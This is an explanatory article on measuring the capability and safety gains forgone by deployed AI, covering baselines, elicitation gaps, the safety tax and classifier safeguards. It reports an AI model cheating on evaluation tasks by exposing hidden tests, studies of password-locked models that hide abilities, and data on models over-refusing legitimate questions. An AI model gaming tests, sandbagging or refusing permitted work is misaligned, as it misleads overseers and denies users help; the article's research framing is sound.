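# Measuring the Capability and Safety Gains Forgone from Deployed AI

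## What a forgone gain is and what it is measured against

A forgone gain is the difference between what a deployed AI system delivered and what a better system, better use of the same system, or an earlier release would have delivered. The term covers both benefits, such as earlier diagnoses, and safety, such as crashes that a safer system would have prevented. It is related to opportunity cost in economics, which is the value of the best option that a choice rules out. A hospital deciding how its doctors should use a diagnostic tool relies on an estimate of the forgone gain, often unstated, and so does a regulator that delays a product.

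A forgone gain is hard to measure because one of the two performance levels it compares was never observed. That level, the counterfactual baseline, is the performance people would have seen under an alternative. The baseline comes from a comparison system, which can be a real or hypothetical system, policy or pattern of use. Two analysts can agree on every recorded fact and still report very different forgone gains because they chose different comparison systems.

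### The formulas, with an invented example

Write V for the value of an outcome, in whatever unit matters: cancers found, hours saved, deaths averted. The realised gain R is what the AI added, and the forgone gain F is what a feasible alternative would have added on top:

$$R = V(\text{actual}) - V(\text{no AI})$$

$$F = V(\text{feasible alternative}) - V(\text{actual})$$

The actual outcome cancels in the sum R + F, leaving V(feasible alternative) − V(no AI), the total gain that was available. The share of that gain captured is R/(R + F).

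Suppose 100 patients have a cancer that shows on a scan. Doctors working alone would miss 20 of them. Doctors with an AI tool, used the way they actually use it, miss 17. The best feasible way of working with the tool would miss only 12, perhaps because doctors would overrule it less often when it is right. The numbers of cancers found are then 80, 83 and 88, so R = 83 − 80 = 3, F = 88 − 83 = 5, and the share captured is 3/8, or 37.5%.

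Now keep the patients, the doctors and the 17 missed cancers, and change only the alternative.

| Alternative | Cancers missed under it | R | F | Share captured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same tool, slightly better habits | 15 | 3 | 2 | 60% |
| Same tool, best feasible use | 12 | 3 | 5 | 37.5% |
| A better tool already on sale | 9 | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| A perfect tool that nobody has built | 0 | 3 | 17 | 15% |

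The vendor could advertise 60% and a critic could complain of 15% without either making an arithmetic mistake, because they define "feasible" differently.

The share is also the least reliable of the three numbers. If the tool made doctors worse, R is negative and the share usually is too. If the alternative is barely better than no AI, the denominator is close to zero and a difference of one patient changes the share greatly. The share doesn't show scale either. 3 cancers out of 8 and 300 out of 800 give the same percentage, so R and F are worth reporting separately.

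### Why one of the two outcomes always goes unobserved

Both R and F are causal effects in the sense that statisticians use. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, set out the standard account, which he credits to the statistician Donald Rubin. Take a unit u, for instance one patient, and two treatments, t and c. The unit has two potential outcomes: the one that would follow if it received t and the one that would follow if it received c. The effect of t on u is the difference between them,

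$$Y_t(u) - Y_c(u),$$

and it is always an effect relative to c. There is no such thing as the effect of t on its own. Since the patient receives either t or c, nobody can observe both terms, and Holland named this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference.

In the cancer example, the hospital's records contain only the 17 missed cancers, and only after they are discovered later. The 20 and the 12 are estimates. R and F therefore each have a different unobserved term, and the share captured depends on both.

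Holland described two ways around the problem. One is to test the same unit twice and assume that it stays the same between trials. For example, a doctor reads a scan alone, then reads it again with the AI, and the analyst compares the readings. This works if the time of the reading makes no difference (Holland's "temporal stability") and the first reading does not affect the second ("causal transience"). A doctor who remembers the scan breaks the second assumption. The other way is to estimate an average effect instead of an individual one, by giving the tool to some doctors but not to comparable others and taking the difference between the group means. Both ways rest on assumptions that Holland judged usually untestable, though they can be more or less plausible. His examples are a light switch, which most people would happily flick twice to learn its effect, and a year-long arithmetic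 course, which no fourth-grader can take for the first time twice. Likewise, the assumptions behind repeated trials are more plausible for an AI model answering a test question than for a doctor who has worked with one for a year.

His account also requires that every unit could have been exposed to each treatment in the comparison, which matters for forgone gains. A patient scanned last spring could have had her scan read with a rival tool then on the market, but not with a tool that did not exist.

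### Four baselines

Most estimates of what an AI system did or failed to do use one of four baselines.

The baseline of no AI gives R. This baseline is hard to specify because a hospital without the tool would have made other changes, and might have paid for a second doctor to read each scan. An analyst who compares the tool with a single unaided reader assumes that the hospital would have spent the money on something other than reading scans.

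When the baseline is the best use of the existing system, the analyst holds the AI model fixed and varies the people, prompts, settings or workflow around it. F then measures waste in deployment. When the baseline is a better system that already exists, F measures the gain lost through the choice of product or a late upgrade. The analyst can run that system for comparison, though perhaps not on the same patients. The last baseline is a system that was never built. No one can run it, so the analyst has to model its performance or argue for an estimate.

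Epidemiologists faced the same choice when they began to estimate how much disease a risk factor causes. *Burden of disease from inadequate water, sanitation and hygiene* lists four alternatives to a population's actual exposure. The theoretical minimum is the exposure with the lowest risk, whether or not it is attainable. The plausible minimum is imaginable but not likely soon. The feasible minimum is a level that some population has actually reached, and the cost-effective minimum takes account of what the reduction would cost. For diarrhoeal disease, the analysis used the plausible minimum, a world in which everyone boils and filters their drinking water, washes their hands with soap after possible faecal contact and lives where basic sanitation covers more than 75% of the community. These stated conditions let readers see how demanding the alternative is. In the cancer example, "feasible"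 in the epidemiologists' sense would mean that some hospital already misses only 12 in 100 with the same tool, which is a stricter test than most people have in mind when they say that something could have been done.

*Global, regional, and national comparative risk assessment*, from the Global Burden of Disease study for 2015, separates attributable burden, the present disease that different exposure in the past would have prevented, from avoidable burden, the future disease that a change now could prevent. Forgone gains correspond to attributable burden. If a hospital missed five cancers last year because it used its tool poorly, it may not be able to catch five more next year by using the tool well, since the tool, the patients and the doctors' habits will have changed.

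AI researchers already compute something very like the share captured, under other names. In weak-to-strong training, a small model labels the data on which a large model trains, as a stand-in for humans who supervise a system abler than themselves. The usual score, which *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) credits to Burns and colleagues (2023), is the performance gap recovered:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{weak-to-strong} - \text{weak}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{weak}}$$

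This is R/(R + F) with the small model's performance in place of "no AI". The ceiling is the performance of a large model trained on correct labels, so both ends of the scale are measured. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) used a fraction of the same form for safety benchmarks, but its ceiling is the benchmark's maximum score of 1, whether or not any model could reach it. A value of 0.5 there means closing half of a gap that models may be unable to close completely, rather than half of a gap between two measured results.

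Even a measured ceiling may not hold outside the setting where it was measured. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), two human researchers spent seven days working with a pair of small open models and recovered 0.23 of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then raised that figure to 0.97. When Anthropic tried the best of the resulting methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training set-up, it found no statistically significant improvement.

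### Safety gains and the problem of the moving baseline

The same formulas for R and F measure safety gains when V is harm avoided. In the cancer example, the harm might be needless biopsies. If doctors alone would order 60, doctors with the tool order 50, and the best feasible use would lead to 45, the realised safety gain is 10 and the forgone gain is 5.

Forgone gains are harder to judge when one decision affects both capability and safety. Suppose the hospital sets the tool to raise an alarm only when its confidence is very high. Doctors then miss two more cancers and order 20 fewer biopsies. Compared with the old setting, the hospital has forgone a capability gain and secured a safety gain. We can't use a single number to judge whether it chose well until someone decides how many extra biopsies are acceptable to avoid one missed cancer.

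For the most capable general-purpose models, the usual safety measure is marginal risk, the difference in risk relative to a chosen baseline. Developers use different baselines. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) found comparisons with human performance, earlier states of the world, a company's own previous model and competitors' models. The last two baselines change as new models are released. If three successive releases each add two expected serious incidents a year compared with the one before, each has a marginal risk of two, but after the third there are six more expected incidents a year than there would be without any of them. *Open Problems* calls this a "boiling frog" dynamic. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) objects to using existing models as a baseline for the same reason, but grants that comparing a single release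 with other available models can be informative.

Fixing the baseline at "no AI" would stop the drift, but it would also attribute to each new model risks that would remain if its developer withdrew it. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) leaves open whether the baseline should include current AI systems at all, and if so, whether a company's own systems count or only its competitors'. If the baseline includes systems that competitors are expected to release, each company may behave recklessly because it expects the others to.

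### Harm and benefit against a default action

The most developed mathematics for this choice comes from work on the concept of harm. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, began from a common philosophical view, the counterfactual comparative account, on which an action harms a person if she would have been better off without it. They replaced "without it" with an explicit default action, written ā. If an agent takes action a in circumstances x and outcome y follows, the harm is

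$$h(a,x,y)=\int_{y^*} P(Y_{\bar a}=y^*\mid a,x,y)\,\max\{0,\;U(\bar a,x,y^*)-U(a,x,y)\}$$

where U is the utility of the person affected. In words: given what did happen, use a causal model to work out how likely each outcome y* would have been under the default, and average the amount by which the person would have been better off, counting zero wherever she would have been worse off. The benefit b is the same expression with the two utilities swapped. Richens and colleagues then proved that the two add up as one would hope:

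$$E[U\mid a] - E[U\mid \bar a] = E[b] - E[h]$$

The left side equals R when the default is "no AI" and −F when the default is the feasible alternative. The forgone gain, F, is therefore the expected harm minus the expected benefit of what was actually done, both measured relative to the better alternative.

The decomposition matters because treatments with the same average effect can do different amounts of harm. Richens and colleagues imagine a disease that kills half of those who go untreated. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, while treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Under either treatment 80% of patients survive, 30 percentage points more than with no treatment. But treatment 1 harms nobody, while treatment 2 has an expected harm of 0.1, because 10% of all patients die from it who would have lived untreated. Its expected benefit is 0.4, so the net gain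 is still 0.3. Similarly, the five cancers forgone in the earlier example could be five patients whom the better practice would have saved, or nine it would have saved minus four it would have lost. Survival rates are the same in both cases, so distinguishing them requires a causal model of who responds to what, and the estimate of harm depends on the accuracy of that model.

In the same paper, Richens and colleagues used a dose-response model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, based on real trial data, and measured harm against a dose of zero. They found that a dose somewhat below the most effective one cut expected harm by 90% and gave up only 2% of the treatment effect.

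The measured harm still depends on the choice of default action, as an example in an appendix to *Counterfactual harm* shows. A patient receives no treatment and dies. If the person who did nothing was a bystander, the natural default is no treatment. The bystander's action matches that default, so the harm is zero, and the bystander only failed to benefit the patient. If the person was a doctor whose guidelines required treatment 1, the default is treatment 1 and the harm is positive. Using the figures above, it is 0.6, the chance that treatment 1 would have cured a patient who was otherwise going to die. The two cases differ only in what the patient was entitled to expect, which no dataset records. Richens and colleagues offer no general rule for choosing the default and regard the freedom to choose it as a strength of the definition.

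Another of their cases bears on the use of competitors' models as a baseline. Alice steals Bob's golf clubs, but if she had not, Eve would have stolen them a moment later. Alice did no harm if harm is measured by total consequences, but she did if it is measured by the direct effect of her act, given that Eve did not in fact steal the clubs. A developer who defends a risky release by saying that a rival was about to publish something similar is using the first measure, and a critic can use the second without disputing any fact.

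Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, proposed a rival definition that uses a default level of utility instead of a default action. Roughly, an action harms someone if it causes her to end up below that level when an alternative would have left her better off, even if still below it. By this definition, many forgone gains are not harms, because the person is already at or above the default level without them. The appendix to *Counterfactual harm* objects to fixed levels with the example of a lottery winner who loses half of the jackpot to a thief. She is still rich, but the thief has harmed her. Setting her default at the full jackpot would avoid this objection, but then someone must choose the level case by case, much as Richens and colleagues must choose the action.

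### Utility as a change in what the user can do

So far V has been an outcome that someone could count, such as cancers found. Many evaluations of AI count something more convenient, usually the quality of the system's output on a benchmark, and Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, argue that this is the wrong quantity. Among the 28 deployments they reviewed is the Epic Sepsis model, a hospital warning system that had done well in internal validation and then missed 67% of sepsis cases in use. They propose to define a system's utility as the counterfactual change in what its user can achieve:

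$$U = C_{\text{after}} - C_{\text{before}}$$

C is a list of measurable indicators, such as decision quality, retention of what was learned and safety, for a particular user with a particular goal in a particular setting. U is therefore also a list, and any entry in it can be negative. Mondal and Bhardwaj allow a weighted total for people who must rank systems, but they treat it as a way to report results, because a total can hide that the system made a group of users worse off.

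"Before" in the definition can mean the user's ability before she first used the system, which suits a question about lasting change, or her unassisted ability at the same moment, which suits a question about help on the spot. Suppose a programmer finishes 10 tasks a week before she gets an AI assistant. Six months later she finishes 14 with it and, in a week when it is switched off, 8 without it. The help on the spot is 14 − 8 = 6 tasks a week, and the lasting change in her own ability is 8 − 10 = −2. Her fall in skill makes the lasting change negative and also makes the help on the spot larger.

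The earlier baseline can be observed, but it is a counterfactual only under Holland's assumption of stability. A junior programmer would probably have improved in six months without any assistant. If she would have reached 12 tasks a week, the lasting effect is −4, measured against that 12 and not the 10 her employer recorded in the first week. The definition also gives only the realised gain. Measuring the forgone gain requires a third quantity, which is what the same programmer could have done with a better assistant or with better habits in using this one.

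## Testing the same model under different settings

An analyst can run the alternative directly when it is the same model in another set-up. The weights (the numbers a model learns in training) stay fixed while the analyst changes the prompt, the tools, the amount of reasoning or the budget. The estimate is the difference between the two scores. A model starts each test with no memory of the last one, so repeated trials come close to meeting Holland's conditions. The analyst still has to decide which set-up counts as the actual one and what counts as success.

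### The elicitation gap

The elicitation gap is the difference between what a model scores in a given set-up and what it can score with better prompts, tools or settings. Write P(m, s) for the score of model m in set-up s, and S for all the set-ups the analyst tried. The measured gap is then

$$E(m,s)=\max_{s'\in S}P(m,s')-P(m,s)$$

This gap equals the forgone gain F if people use the model in set-up s. If s is used only for testing, the gap measures how far the test understates the product's performance, and no user has lost anything.

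On the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the ARC Prize foundation published two scores for the model on its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, 62.7% and 99.9%. The benchmark is a set of small turn-based games without instructions. A model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing, and it scores better if it needs few actions compared with human testers. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* attributes the difference to the harness, the software that connects the model to the game. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the visible notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work.

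OpenAI had found the same weakness two months earlier with its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game afresh each turn. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the dropping of old moves with summaries, and Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% with about a sixth of the output. OpenAI has an obvious interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra point the same way:

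| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The two headline scores differ in reasoning effort as well as harness: 62.7% was at "max" effort and 99.9% at "high". When effort is equal, the gap between harnesses ranges from 36 to 80 points depending on the effort level, so no single figure describes Astra's elicitation gap on this benchmark. The Provider Adapter was also cheaper at every effort level ($17,332 against $26,098 at "max"), so the weaker set-up can't be defended on cost, as weaker set-ups usually are.

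Whether anyone forgoes these points depends on the product they use. OpenAI says that ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex already retain reasoning and condense long conversations. The Provider Adapter is therefore close to what their users have, and the Standard harness understates the performance they get. A developer who connects to the same model through OpenAI's older interface and discards the reasoning does lose performance. ARC Prize has kept the Standard harness because it gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and now reports both results.

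Changing both the model and its settings in one comparison causes confusion. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* traced a widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8% in the Standard harness, which TNW's own coverage had also used. Of the 92-point gap, 55 points remain when both models use the Standard harness, and the other 37 come from Astra's change of harness and effort. This split depends on whether the model or the settings are changed first, because Sol would also have gained from the better harness.

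### What counts as success

A harness changes what the model does. The scoring rule can matter as much, even when the model's behaviour has already been recorded. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates frontier models, found this with GPT-5.6 Sol. METR usually estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of software task at which the model succeeds half the time. A task's length is the time a skilled human needs to complete it.

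Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its standard agent software. By cheating METR means exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task Sol packed code into its intermediate submissions that exposed the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that detailed the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon under three rules:

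| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. Only five of the suite's 228 tasks run to 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmarks and the general trend that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models.

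Counting a cheat as a failure seems right for measuring the realised gain, because an employer who wanted working software gains nothing from a program that copies out the test's answers. But the same rule can understate what the model could do, because a model that cheats on a task might have solved it honestly if cheating had been impossible. METR also thinks the wording of prompts and task instructions affects how often models cheat, so part of the difference between 11.3 hours and the true ceiling could be an elicitation gap.

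Counting cheating as a success rather than a failure can reverse a comparison between products. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had earlier reached a horizon of at least 16 hours. Someone who chose Sol instead forwent a gain if cheating counts as a failure, but probably forwent nothing if it counts as a success.

### How far published tests lag behind the best models

Most people learn what AI can do from published studies, which often test models well behind the best available. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) measured this gap. The researchers searched the OpenAlex database of academic papers for work on language models published between January 2022 and April 2026, and found 112,303 candidates, of which 18,574 qualified as evaluations. They ranked the tested models by the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that the research organisation Epoch AI combines from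 many benchmarks. GPT-5 scores 150 on this index. For each paper, they subtracted the tested models' score from that of the best model publicly available at the time of the test.

The median gap across 12,668 papers was 10.45 ECI points, and it grew by 4.07 points a year. For scale, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart. Some of the gap arose because newer models came out before researchers ran their tests, and some because researchers chose a cheaper model from the same family, such as GPT-4o-mini when GPT-4o was available.

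Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate most of the test dates behind their headline figure of 10.45 points, because only 18.4% of the papers available in full text state when the researchers ran their tests. In the 746 papers that state a date and test a model with an ECI score, the median gap was 3.52 points, about a third of the headline figure. Perhaps researchers who report the date also take more care to use a current model. Or the estimated dates may be too late, which would mean comparing the tested model with rivals that did not exist at the time of the test. The direction of the result is the same either way, but 10.45 is a poor input for other calculations.

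It is also a distance between models and doesn't measure the effect of prompts or tools. Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any study with a better model, and they caution that results from models further behind the frontier are not necessarily further from the truth. A paper that found a model unable to diagnose a disease might have reached the same result with the best model on sale. The audit establishes more firmly that readers usually can't tell whether it would have. Among papers on reasoning models, which can work through a problem at length before answering, 21.2% of full texts disclose whether reasoning was on or off. Yet an estimated 52.5% of all audited abstracts state their conclusions about "AI" in general.

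To show how several handicaps could compound, Gringras and Salahshoor multiply the fraction of performance that a study retains under each one. Their example starts from Claude Opus 4.6's score of 80.8% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, and ends with about 12% of frontier capability. They call it an illustration, and two of its features make it unsuitable to quote as a measurement.

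The multiplication assumes that the handicaps are independent, which can be checked against ARC Prize's results for Astra. In the Provider Adapter, switching reasoning from "max" to "none" retained 98% of the score (96.7/98.6). Keeping reasoning at "max" but moving to the Standard harness retained 64% (62.7/98.6). If the two handicaps were independent, combining them would retain 0.98 × 0.64, or about 62%, but Astra retained only 36% (35.2/98.6). The Provider Adapter made up for almost all of the missing reasoning, while the Standard harness did not. Assuming independence therefore understates the combined loss here, though it would overstate the loss where one handicap makes another irrelevant.

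Four of the factors also involve a change of model:

| Factor | Fraction retained | Change of model |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 0.90 | Opus 4.6 to Opus 4 |
| Tier | 0.88 | Opus 4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| Scaffold (the surrounding agent software) | 0.53 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Tools | 0.69 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-4o |

Each of the four comparisons starts from the model where the previous one ended, so their product, 0.29, is in effect a comparison between Opus 4.6 and GPT-4o, a much older model, with some differences in software as well. It doesn't estimate what a user of Opus 4.6 would lose through bad settings. The remaining factors multiply to about 0.41, and some of them are interpolated.

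### Why the best score found is only a lower bound

The formula for the elicitation gap uses the best score from the set-ups that somebody has tried. Trying another set-up can raise that score but never lower it, so the score is a lower bound on the model's ceiling, and the measured gap is a lower bound on the true gap. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, but TNW reports that Nvidia later built a harness in which the same model cleared every level. Anyone who had taken 30.2% as the ceiling would have concluded that no further gain was possible. The best score can overstate the ceiling, however, if an analyst reports the luckiest of many noisy runs or gives credit for cheating.

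Researchers have tested elicitation methods on models in which they had hidden an ability themselves, so they knew how well the models could perform. For *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained language models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a weaker model otherwise. Further training on a few good demonstrations often restored the ability without the password. When the researchers had no demonstrations and could only score answers, reinforcement learning often worked too, but less reliably. These experiments are evidence that training can bring out abilities that prompts miss, but they do not guarantee that it will find every ability in a much larger model that nobody has deliberately locked.

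The distinction matters most for dangerous abilities, where a score that is too low makes a model look safe. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model, describes biological tests on a variant with its harmlessness safeguards removed. Even that variant considered refusing or underperformed on a small fraction of the tasks, though Anthropic thinks the effect is too small to change its conclusions. In the chemical tests, people with more expertise and more skill at eliciting answers got more from the model, so the highest capability a test finds depends partly on who does the testing.

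### The safety tax

Training a model to refuse harmful requests can make it worse at other things. The general performance that it loses in this way is the safety tax, also called the alignment tax. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, define it as

$$\Delta_{\text{tax}}=\Phi(\text{before})-\Phi(\text{after})$$

where Φ is the model's score on a set of general tests before and after safety training. A positive Δ is a loss. The gain in safety does not appear in the formula, so it has to stand beside the tax as a separate number.

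Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, ran this comparison on s1.1-7B, a small open reasoning model. They tested it on four benchmarks of science, mathematics and general knowledge and on three sets of harmful requests. Before safety training, its average reasoning score was 57.8%, and it responded safely to 38.3% of the harmful requests. They then trained it on DirectRefusal, a set of examples in which a short, fixed piece of reasoning is followed directly by a refusal. Safe responses rose to 99.5%, but the average reasoning score fell by 39.3 points to 18.5%. On one set of mathematics problems, accuracy fell from 81.4% to 10.2%.

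Xie and colleagues suspected that the damage came from the style of the examples. Developers usually take safety examples from another model or from human writers, and training on them pulls a model away from its own way of reasoning. So they asked s1.1-7B to reword each example, threw out failed rewordings in favour of the originals, and trained a fresh copy of the model on the result. They repeated the experiment with two other safety datasets:

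| Safety dataset | Reasoning, original examples | Reasoning, reworded examples | Safety, original examples | Safety, reworded examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 48.7% | 99.5% | 96.3% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% | 98.4% | 98.1% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 42.3% | 98.4% | 98.4% |

With DirectRefusal, rewording recovered 30.2 of the 39.3 lost points, or 77% (calculated the same way as the performance gap recovered), while safety fell by 3.2 points. The 39.3 points are measured against the untrained model, which a responsible developer could not have released because it gave unsafe responses to most of the harmful requests. The 30.2 points are the difference between two models of roughly similar safety, so they are much closer to the gain forgone by a developer who used the original examples.

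In the original examples, the tax depends heavily on the method, ranging from 17 points for STAR-1 to 39 for DirectRefusal even though the safety scores are nearly equal. The models differed more in safety on a separate test, BeaverTails, where those trained on R1-ACT still produced harmful content for about 40% of the prompts, compared with fewer than 2% for those trained on DirectRefusal.

Some of the measured tax may be an elicitation gap. Xie and colleagues allowed 5,000 tokens (word fragments) for reasoning and answer together, and a model that runs past such a limit fails questions it could have solved. Before any safety training, s1.1-7B scored 28.7% on the general-knowledge test, compared with 57.4% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary model of the same size that they ran for reference. Results from a seven-billion-parameter model retrained in full on one narrow dataset are also weak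 evidence about the tax when a large company mixes safety examples with much other training.

### Is the tax avoidable?

Two other groups have tried to reduce the tax by changing how the model learns. A training step moves the weights in the direction, called the gradient, that most improves performance on the training examples. Sun, Zhang and colleagues compute gradients on a small sample of general tasks, find the part of each safety gradient that points along those directions, and remove it:

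$$\tilde g_{\text{safe}}=g_{\text{safe}}-U(U^{\top}g_{\text{safe}})$$

Here the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors that span the general-task directions. What remains can still make the model safer, and a small enough step leaves performance on the sampled tasks unchanged. With a standard two-stage safety procedure, the average gain across all tests rose from 33.98% to 42.74% on a Qwen model and from 19.74% to 32.98% on a Llama model. These averages combine safety and general performance, so they show a better trade-off but not the size of the remaining tax. The researchers present interference between gradients as one of several sources of the tax.

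In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) report that their method effectively eliminates the tax in models of 1.5 billion to 671 billion parameters. They train on safety and reasoning problems together and correct the safety gradient only when it conflicts with the reasoning gradient. They define the tax so that it can't go below zero, so a model that reasons better after training has a tax of zero.

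Because the joint training includes reasoning problems, the model could lose reasoning ability from the safety examples and regain it from those problems. Suppose a model scores 60 both before and after joint training, but would have reached 66 if trained on the reasoning problems alone. The tax is 0 measured against the starting model, but 6 measured against the model the developer could have had with the same reasoning data. Sun, Liu and colleagues use this second, stricter baseline when they analyse a single training step. They show mathematically that the correction removes the main term of the loss at each step, leaving smaller terms that depend on the square of the step size. This is good evidence that safety need not reduce reasoning ability. Whether the tax on a finished model is exactly zero depends on which baseline the experimenter used.

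### Questions that models refuse although they could answer

A general benchmark can miss a loss that affects only a few subjects. In *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2026) asked 26 models 864 survey questions about 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. They measured accuracy against human answers to the same questions. Fully trained models refused 23.9% of the sensitive questions, on subjects such as religious tolerance or the acceptance of gay people, and 12.4% of the benign ones. Zahraei and colleagues call this 11.5-point difference the safety tax.

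This quantity compares two groups of questions in one model, whereas Δ compares one set of questions before and after training. The groups are small (29 sensitive questions and 47 benign), and a model may decline to answer for reasons unrelated to safety. For example, a model asked how important family is in its life can reasonably reply that it is an AI, and the study counts that reply as a refusal.

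Better evidence comes from following one model through its training. OLMo-32B refused 9.3% of the sensitive questions after its first stage of training on examples, 18.6% after the next stage and 35.7% after the last, while the accuracy of the answers it did give rose slightly. Zahraei and colleagues also looked at the probabilities that models assigned to the permitted answers when they refused. On a scale where 1 matches the national survey average, these hidden answers scored 0.718, compared with 0.690 for the answers that models gave freely. When the researchers removed the internal signal associated with refusal, the models gave the hidden answers. So the knowledge had survived the training, but users had lost access to it. The pattern is narrower than the paper's title suggests, because the difference in average accuracy disappeared when the researchers widened the sensitive group to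 222 questions.

The loss also varied between models, so it was not a fixed consequence of safety. GPT-5 had almost no excess refusals and the highest accuracy on the sensitive questions, whereas ALLaM-7B, a model specialised in Arabic, had an excess of 37.6 points. Among models of known size, size did not predict the excess.

### One model released with two sets of safeguards

Developers also put safeguards around a finished model, usually a classifier, which is a smaller AI system that reads requests and answers and intervenes when it detects a dangerous subject. In June 2026 Anthropic released one set of weights in two forms, which comes close to a controlled experiment on this kind of safeguard. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small number of vetted partners with the relevant safeguards lifted. Claude Fable 5 went to the public with classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and some other subjects.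 When one of these classifiers triggers in Anthropic's apps, an older model (Claude Opus 4.8 at the time of release) answers instead.

The summary table in the system card gives scores for both forms on four benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | Difference | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 95.5% | 95% | 0.5 | 88.6% |
| SWE-bench Pro (harder repairs) | 80.3% | 80% | 0.3 | 69.2% |
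| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 88.0% | 84.3% | 3.7 | 82.7% |
| OSWorld-Verified (operating a computer) | 85.0% | 85.0% | 0 | 83.4% |

The safeguards barely lowered scores on three of the four benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified could hardly have shown a large difference, because both scores were so close to the top of the scale. This kind of compression is common. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites an analysis that found high or very high saturation, meaning little difference between the best models, in 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks.

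Terminal-Bench is more informative because Anthropic also reports that 20.9% of Fable's trials triggered a safeguard and continued with Opus 4.8. If those trials had been a random sample, and Opus had handled them from the start, the expected loss would be 20.9% of the 5.3-point gap between Mythos and Opus, or 1.1 points. The actual loss was 3.7 points, more than three times as large. Perhaps the classifiers trigger on the tasks where Mythos is furthest ahead of Opus, or switching models partway through a task itself lowers the score. Some of the loss may also be noise, since Mythos's score averages 445 trials.

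People who use Fable through the API can lose more capability because, by default, the API blocks flagged requests and returns a reason instead of passing them to Opus. If every flagged trial had failed as a result, Fable would have scored at most 79.1% on Terminal-Bench.

The four benchmarks also leave out the subjects that the safeguards target. Anthropic gives no score for Fable on ProgramBench, in which a model must rebuild a program from its compiled form, because the cybersecurity classifiers block the task. Anthropic says Fable performs much like Opus 4.8 in cybersecurity generally, so its users lose the advantage that Mythos has over Opus there. The four published differences average about one point, but that figure doesn't accurately describe the effect on either a web developer or a security researcher. Anthropic repeated the arrangement in September with Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude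 Mythos 5.1 (*System Card*, 2026).

### How often safeguards block legitimate requests

No published figure shows what share of legitimate requests Fable 5's safeguards blocked. The available rates count all triggers, whether or not the request was legitimate, and some are shares of sessions and others of tasks. Tech Jack Solutions' *Fable 5's Visible Fallback Is Live* reports Anthropic's early estimate that fewer than 5% of sessions triggered a switch of model. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that roughly 8% of tasks triggered the safeguards when the testing firm Artificial Analysis ran its index of ten tests before the launch. On Terminal-Bench the figure was 20.9%. Each rate depends on how many of the tasks resemble cybersecurity or biology.

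A rough calculation still suggests that most triggers come from legitimate users. Suppose 5% of sessions trigger a safeguard and one session in a thousand is malicious. Even if the classifiers catch every malicious session, these sessions account for only 2% of the triggers.

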